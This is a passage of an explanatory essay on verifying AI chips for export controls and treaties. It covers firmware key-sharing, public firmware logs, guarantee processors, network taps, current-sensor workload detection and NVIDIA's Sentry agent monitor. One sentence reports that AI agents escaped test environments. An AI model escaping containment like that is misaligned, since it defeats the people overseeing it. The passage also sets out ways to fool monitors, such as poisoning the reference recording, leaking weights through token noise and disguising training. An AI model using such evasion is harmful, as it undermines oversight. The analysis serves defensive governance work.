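NVIDIA's software is meant to let customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs when they are audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA also designed the GPU, certified its key and runs the servers that time its replies. The Bureau is the only party involved that is independent of both the seller and the customer. It could run its own timing servers, but it would still have only NVIDIA's certificates to show that the signatures on the replies came from real chips.

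Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. The company also continues to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there.

These visits also depend on the designer's word. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over the suspected diversion of chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed by saying it had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The count may well be right, but the seller made it, and a regulator wanting independent evidence would have to send its own inspectors.

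In its 2025 denial, NVIDIA distinguished hard-wired controls, which it opposed, from optional software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence is software that customers knowingly install, but it is no longer optional for the neoclouds covered by the new requirement. Beijing had not accepted the distinction even when the tool was voluntary, and its regulator asked whether location features could serve as backdoors.

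### What American law would require of designers

Congress may soon require location checks for more customers. Representatives and senators introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed that bill's chip provisions with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

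Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed in early December 2026 to put the Act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

The Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the committee's version would also require chipmakers to report credible information that somebody had diverted their products, and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against theft and misuse. The bill changed little on its way into the defence package, so these duties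 have probably survived.

An industry group that includes NVIDIA earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Fleet Intelligence now looks like an obvious way for NVIDIA to comply, if the Commerce Department accepts software that the customer installs.

The Act would oblige designers to help check their customers but leave the designers largely unchecked. None of its reported provisions would make a designer disclose its circuits or firmware, share its signing key or let somebody else certify its chips. The Act could also make a treaty between rivals harder to reach, because the Chinese regulator cited proposals of this kind when it summoned NVIDIA.

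A separate bill might make it riskier for a designer to lie to its own government. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, whistleblowers whose information led to a successful export-control case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines, and employers could not punish them for reporting. The bill concerns smuggling, not backdoors, but an engineer who knew that a company was hiding diverted chips would have some protection and a financial reason to report it.

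### The three cases again

An American regulator that checks American cloud companies has the best grounds for trusting the designer. It can fine NVIDIA, demand its documents and question its staff, so it does not have to rely on customers to punish dishonesty. Suppose, as in the opening example, that the regulator is 95% confident in each of the other three premises. Raising its confidence in the designer from 95% to 99% would then raise its confidence in the whole chain only from about 81% to 85%. The regulator would therefore do better to spend its effort on the owners.

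The designer earns money from the customers it helps to check. Even an honest designer may put performance before security. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security.

A state that runs a rival's chips, as China does, has some leverage as a customer. It could also accept a risk for a commercial chatbot that it would refuse for a weapons laboratory. Chinese guidance on the H20, for example, reportedly discouraged using the chip most strongly for government and security work.

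A state that checks a rival's home-designed chips has almost no leverage over the designer. If an American Verifier found a backdoor in Huawei's accelerators, it could not take away Huawei's Chinese customers, and the Chinese government might have ordered the backdoor. The penalty would have to fall on the Chinese government, which could lose the agreement and the benefits of the other side's restraint. That threat might deter a backdoor if the government valued the agreement more than a secret training run and the Verifier could show other states that the flaw was deliberate.

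Such a Verifier might think the designer is only 50% likely to be honest, which in the opening example capped confidence in the whole chain at 50%. Increasing its confidence in the designer to 80% would raise its confidence in the chain from about 43% to about 69%. Reducing its dependence on the designer would therefore help more than any improvement to seals, inspections or custody.

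## Ways to share, check or avoid trust in the designer

Once a chip is in use, most of the designer's power over it comes from the key that signs its firmware. A Verifier could ask for a share of that key, leave the key with the designer but make every use of it public, or gather evidence with equipment that somebody else designed. Each option reduces how much the Verifier has to trust the designer, but requires it to trust somebody else a little more.

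### Sharing the signing key

A chip can demand two signatures before it runs any firmware, as Caliptra does with the vendor's and the owner's. Alternatively, two parties can each hold part of one key and produce a single ordinary signature, so the chip's own check doesn't have to change. In the earlier RSA example, the signer's secret number was 2,753. The designer could hold 1,000 and the Verifier 1,753, which add up to the secret. Each raises the firmware's hash, 2,790, to the power of its own number:

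2,790¹⁰⁰⁰ mod 3,233 = 1,904 and 2,790¹⁷⁵³ mod 3,233 = 3,177.

Multiplying the results gives

1,904 × 3,177 mod 3,233 = 65,

which is the same signature as before. Neither party can produce it alone. More elaborate versions of the method let any two of three parties sign, or any three of five.

Splitting a designer's existing key this way would not help, because the designer has had the whole key for years and cannot prove it has deleted every copy. The parties have to generate a new key together, and every chip has to stop accepting the old one. On a chip with an unused key slot in its fuses, the transfer could work as follows.

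1. The designer signs one last firmware version, which writes the new key's hash into the empty slot.
2. The chip restarts with firmware that the parties have signed with the new key.
3. The chip burns the fuse that revokes the designer's key.

The order matters, because a chip that revoked the old key too early might never start again. After the third step, the designer cannot release firmware on its own, even if its government orders it to. As with any revocation, the Verifier would want signed evidence from every chip that its fuse was burned. It would also have to check the boot ROM for any other accepted key that the designer had not disclosed. Outsiders cannot tell whether NVIDIA's GPUs have a spare slot, because even the location of the existing key's hash is not public.

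Shared signing mainly reduces the need to trust the signer's claims about what the firmware does, because the designer can no longer secretly approve a version that lacks logging. It does not protect against hidden circuits or copied device keys. The Verifier also has to review every release, and its signature adds little if its engineers miss a flaw.

### Who can block a patch, and who can disable chips

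Suppose the signers are the designer, the Verifier and an international agency. The percentages below assume that each independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest or losing its key, and a 90% chance of being ready to sign an urgent patch within a day.

| Signatures needed | Who can approve a version without logging | Who can block a patch | Chance that a bad version could be approved | Chance of a patch within a day |
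|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The designer | The designer | 5% | 90% |
| Designer and Verifier | Both together | Either one | 0.25% | 81% |
| Any two of the three | Any two | Any two | 0.73% | 97% |
| Verifier and one of the others | The Verifier with either | The Verifier alone, or the other two together | 0.49% | 89% |

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in version 5 that lets the Prover skip logging, and the designer writes a fix the same day. If both the designer and the Verifier must sign, the fix has to wait until the Verifier's engineers have read it. If any two of the three can sign, the designer and the agency can release it that evening, but they could also release a version with no logging.

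The security of the two-of-three rule therefore depends on who the third signer is. In case B, the designer follows the orders of the Prover's government, so if the third signer were an agency under that government's influence, the government would control two signatures. Making the Prover the third signer would be even worse. A Verifier in this position would insist on the last rule in the table and accept slower patches.

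Any two signers could also approve firmware that stops the accelerators from working, although the Prover could refuse to install it. The Prover loses this protection if updates are compulsory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitoring processor that could block its accelerator unless the owner regularly installs an update, for example every three months. Two of the three signers could then disable every chip by not signing the next update. If the Verifier's signature were always necessary, the Verifier could disable the chips alone.

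One remedy is to require different approvals for different changes, which the design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows. A security patch might need two signatures, and any update that could stop a chip might need three. The design also lets an update change the rules for accepting later updates, so two signers could remove the third unless such a change needed all three signatures. These requirements don't prevent a chip from shutting down because no update arrives. To prevent that, the chip would have to keep running its last approved firmware, which might be flawed.

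### Publishing every firmware release

A designer could keep its signing key but enter the hash of every firmware version it signs in a public log, like the one engineers have proposed for server controllers. The chips, or the people who check their attestations, would reject any version missing from the log, so a special version for one customer would show up there as an unexplained entry.

The usual way to stop anyone from editing old entries is to arrange them in a tree. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. Changing any entry changes this top hash. To prove that a firmware version is in the log, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A chip could check this proof before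 running the firmware.

The operator could cheat by keeping two logs and showing the one with the secret version only to the favoured customer's chips. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign the top hash after confirming that the new log extends the old one, and the chips require these signatures. Rival states could each run a witness. The Verifier then must trust that the witnesses do not all collude and that somebody examines the logged versions.

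Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which launched in 2024, applies this idea to AI servers. It handles requests too demanding for an iPhone's own processor, and Apple wanted customers to be able to check that its staff could not read those requests. Before sending a request, the phone gets an attestation of the server's software and encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it.

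Outsiders can inspect much of Apple's server software. Apple promised to publish the software for every production release within 90 days of logging it. It also released the source code of some security-critical parts, provided a tool for running the server software on a Mac, and offered researchers up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. NVIDIA discloses far less about its GPU firmware.

Customers have to trust Apple much more for the hardware. Apple designs the chips and issues the certificates that identify them. During manufacturing it takes high-resolution images of each server's components, and it checks the servers again when they reach the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process, but customers cannot repeat it. Apple also writes the phone software that makes the check. If Apple put a backdoor in the chip's circuits, even an accurate log might not reveal it.

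The arrangement also works because the phone can withhold the customer's data. A Prover training a forbidden model needs nothing from the Verifier, so it can run unlogged software and accept that nobody will believe its report. A firmware log would be stronger if the chip itself blocked unlogged versions, or if the Prover needed a licence that the Verifier issued only after a successful check.

### A separate monitor in a sealed case

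If the Verifier cannot trust the accelerator at all, it can put the monitoring in another device. Petrie and colleagues propose such a design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in a study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Each accelerator shares a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, ideally an open-source one. All instructions and data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through this processor, which can also read part of the accelerator's internal state.

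The guarantee processor holds the key that signs reports. It can combine reports from many devices into a short statement, for example that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the details. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the keys and may also destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification. They want the destructive version for promises about future use, because otherwise an owner could openly remove the monitor and keep using the accelerator.

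The biggest design choice is how close the monitor should be to the accelerator's circuits. A monitor built into the same chip can observe the accelerator best and is hardest to bypass. But the designer would then have to cooperate, and the foundry would make both parts with the same masks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such a monitor to all leading designs would take one to four years. They expect older chips to matter for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years.

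Fitting a separate monitor to existing servers would be quicker. One option is to replace the network card that connects an accelerator to other servers. Petrie and Aarne think a third party might be able to do this without the accelerator's designer. Another option is to plug a device into a spare slot to read the accelerator's memory. This would still depend on the designer, because the readings pass through components that could falsify them. NVIDIA might also have to change its Confidential Computing, which currently blocks such access.

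With a guarantee processor on the data path, the first five premises no longer have to hold for the accelerator, since a hidden circuit or rogue firmware in the GPU cannot sign a false report. They have to hold for the guarantee processor instead, so the Verifier must examine its design, silicon, keys and firmware, and trust whoever builds the enclosure. That may be a good exchange, because the processor is much smaller than a GPU and its makers would have no reason to keep the design secret. The sixth premise remains difficult because a compromised accelerator could scramble its data before sending it. The monitor would then have a complete record of traffic that nobody could interpret without re-running the work.

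FlexHEG is still largely a design. The goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete device. Work continues on parts of it, including the enclosures. The 2027 goal now looks out of reach, especially for a version that has also survived attacks by a state.

### Tapping the network

A monitor can be simpler if it only observes the data passing through the cables. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and hashes everything that enters or leaves. The Verifier keeps the hashes and the Prover keeps the data. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover has to show on a trusted cluster that its declared work produces exactly the data that was hashed. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding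 at least one false one.

When the hashes travel to the Verifier along an optical fibre, a glass splitter sends the Prover a copy of the light. The Prover uses this copy to confirm that only correct hashes are leaving, and the Verifier uses a similar splitter to confirm that the Prover's equipment has not altered them. Each side relies on its own electronics and the physics of the glass.

Some parts of a network message, such as the starting number of a connection, are supposed to be random, and a Prover could hide stolen weights in them. The device replaces these values with numbers that neither side controls. Each side first sends the other a hash of its own random bits, then reveals the bits. The hashes stop either side from changing its bits after seeing the other's. The device then combines the two sets of bits with XOR, which gives 1 wherever they differ. For example, 1011 from the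 Prover and 0110 from the Verifier give 1101.

This design reveals less than logging on the accelerator does. A tap on the outside connection does not record what the chips send one another, so it would not detect a forbidden run directly. The tap is meant to stop the Prover from getting the trained model out of the building.

Even that is not yet secure. A language model's answers vary slightly with the hardware's rounding errors, and the Verifier has to tolerate this when it re-runs them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a Prover could use the tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak could be

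200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which the whole cluster serves customers and the Prover controls every answer. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and some AI companies have already published software that does this for their own models.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but had not built one when they published the design in June 2026. The Verifier would also have to trust whoever guards the building against hidden connections.

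### Measuring the power supply

Current sensors need even less cooperation from the designer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a magnetic probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. Training is recognizable mostly by a brief drop in current when the GPU updates the weights, because it has to wait on memory.

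The GPU reports similar measurements itself, but software under the Prover's control reads them and could replay an old recording. To fool an external probe, the Prover has to change the work itself. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed inference with small updates to a few added weights, 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the dip in current raised that rate to at least 98%.

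A monitor can instead learn what the declared work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with a small model of 168 million weights. On a test day, the monitor caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden between stretches of inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle.

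The weak point of Kimpson's monitor is the recording of honest work used to set its alarm level. The monitor scores each five-second sample by how unusual it looks and sets the alarm at the level that 5% of the samples in this recording exceed. If the Prover secretly trains for about 5% of the recording, the alarm level rises into the range of scores that training produces. Adding 18 training samples (90 seconds) to the 340 genuine ones was enough to hide one kind of concealed training completely. The monitor still flagged ordinary training, so it would have passed a simple test. The Verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

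Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden computing, β, that a perfect power meter could not rule out. They express β as a fraction of what the machine could do in the number format of the declared work. Leaving aside uncertainty about fans and other overheads, it is the smaller of

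h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden and γ × (1 − h).

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each declared operation might need. The hidden work needs at least r_hidden energy per operation and runs γ times as fast, for example because it uses less precise numbers. The first expression is the energy the Prover can hide, and the second is the time it has left.

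Suppose declared work occupies half of a machine and uses between 0.6 and 1 unit of energy per operation. If hidden operations use 0.4 units each and run twice as fast, the energy limit is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.5 and the time limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The lower limit applies, so the Prover could hide up to half of the machine's capacity.

On real A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case β of 1.16 and an actual schedule that hid at least 0.41. The meter alone is therefore weak evidence of the total. β fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the Verifier re-run the declared work and measure its energy, so the meter is useful only with the training transcripts or similar records.

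With external sensors, the Verifier can drop most assumptions about the accelerator's design, keys and firmware, because the accelerator no longer produces the evidence. The Verifier must instead trust the maker of the sensors, the people who witnessed the reference recording and the guards who stop the Prover from tampering with the probe. The evidence is also much less detailed than a weight snapshot. A sensor can show that a GPU was probably training, but it cannot identify the model. Both experiments with current probes used a single GPU, while a large training run would use thousands.

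### NVIDIA's own watchdog

NVIDIA began offering its own separate monitor, Sentry, in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 network processor between the agent and the AI model it uses, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. It can isolate and stop an agent that tries to leave its permitted area, within milliseconds according to NVIDIA.

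This is close to where Petrie and Aarne would put a guarantee processor, which suggests the position is commercially practical. It also offers protection, because an agent that takes over the server's main processor would still not control the BlueField.

But NVIDIA designs the monitor as well as the machines it watches. Jensen Huang described the arrangement as letting agents "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField", as quoted in Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*. All three are NVIDIA products. The monitor gives an independent check to a company that trusts NVIDIA but worries about its agents, but it gives almost nothing to a Verifier that distrusts NVIDIA, because NVIDIA could put a backdoor in both processors or sign bad firmware for both.

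OpenShell, the software that confines the agents on the main processor, is open source, and NVIDIA says others can adapt it to Intel and Arm processors. A Verifier would need something similar for Sentry, so that Sentry could run on a processor from a supplier the Verifier trusted.

### How little computing power a monitor needs

Arms-control researchers have faced the same problem with warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner does not want to reveal the design. A measuring device can compare the object's radiation with that of a known warhead and display only "pass" or "fail". The owner fears that the device will leak the measurements, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a pass.

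*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, 2019) proposes inspecting warheads with a processor made before anyone could have known it might be used for that, when nobody had a motive to tamper with it. The prototype uses the 6502, a 1975 processor mass-produced for ordinary products, including the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, large enough to examine with an optical microscope, and enthusiasts had already published a simulation of the whole circuit. Both sides could buy old chips, pick some at random and take them apart.

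A 6502 could not do most of the monitoring that AI verification needs. It runs at about a million clock cycles per second, and Kimpson's probe took almost 200,000 readings per second. That leaves about five cycles per reading, and even the fastest instruction takes two. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked nearly as well on about 39,000 readings per second. That leaves about 26 cycles per reading, which is enough to store it but probably not to analyse it.

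Hashing weights would be slower still. If the processor needed 1,000 cycles for each byte, one 1.1-gigabyte shard of the kind in the earlier PaLM example would take

1.1 × 10⁹ × 1,000 / 10⁶ = 1.1 million seconds,

or nearly 13 days.

A processor has much less to do if it only keeps a counter or compares two hashes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a circuit by James Petrie that checks the signature on a chip's licence with about 9,000 logic gates. Caliptra's complete subsystem has more than 180 times as many. Both sides could examine every gate in Petrie's circuit, but it checks only the licence and receives no information about what the accelerator computes.

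This suggests dividing the work between two devices. A fast processor could do the hashing or the signal analysis, and each side could repeat the calculation on equipment it trusted. A very simple device that both sides had taken apart and understood would hold the key and sign the result only when the two answers agreed. Old electronics might suit the second device, but the microscope check would matter more than the date on the package, because a state could manufacture a convincing copy of a 6502 today.

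### On-chip against external monitoring

The July 2026 taxonomy by Koopmanschap and Barten hardly compares on-chip and off-chip verification. It lists them as separate ways of checking a chip's activity. Four of its eight proposals include both, and the rest include neither. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external measures might cover older chips without built-in security, and call it an open question whether they could cover every case.

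Their own regime combines both kinds with inspectors, cameras and re-running of declared work, and they expect it to be sufficient. Much of their confidence comes from the last resort of cutting the power to a whole data centre. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is where a dishonest designer matters most.

Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error because they offer the closest view of the work. Engineers could design network taps and sensors for security from the start and add them to existing accelerators. But the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, and sensors would probably need trusted clusters to analyse the results. Baker and colleagues conclude that a state could evade either kind until the technology improves substantially. They would also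 use whistleblowers and interviews, which do not depend on any chip.

For the American regulator in case A, a public firmware log is the best trade-off. The regulator already trusts NVIDIA to a large extent, and the log would reveal any special firmware version made for a favoured customer without slowing down patches. External current sensors would add a check on the owner, who can physically attack the server.

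In case B, the Verifier should put most of its effort into external monitoring. Leaving custody aside, a 50% chance that the designer is honest and 95% for each of the other two premises make the chip's own evidence about 45% likely to be sound. Suppose that a separate monitor is 70% likely to be sound and fails independently. The chance that at least one of them is sound is

1 − 0.55 × 0.30 ≈ 0.84.

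The chip and the external monitor both depend on finding every chip and keeping it under guard. If we are 95% confident of that, our overall confidence is about 79% with both, compared with 43% for the chip alone. The 70% for the monitor is a guess, and no external monitor has yet been shown to be that reliable against a state. But even a mediocre monitor helps if the rival's designer has no influence over it.

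A state that runs a rival's chips, as in case C, needs protection from the designer as well as a way to prove its own compliance. It should demand a veto over firmware, to stop the designer from disabling its accelerators with an update or adding code that leaks its models. It could also run its own network tap, which would stop a hidden circuit from sending data abroad through the normal connections. The foreign Verifier would want a tap on the same cables, and the design by Cankaya and colleagues lets both sides use one without trusting each other's processors.
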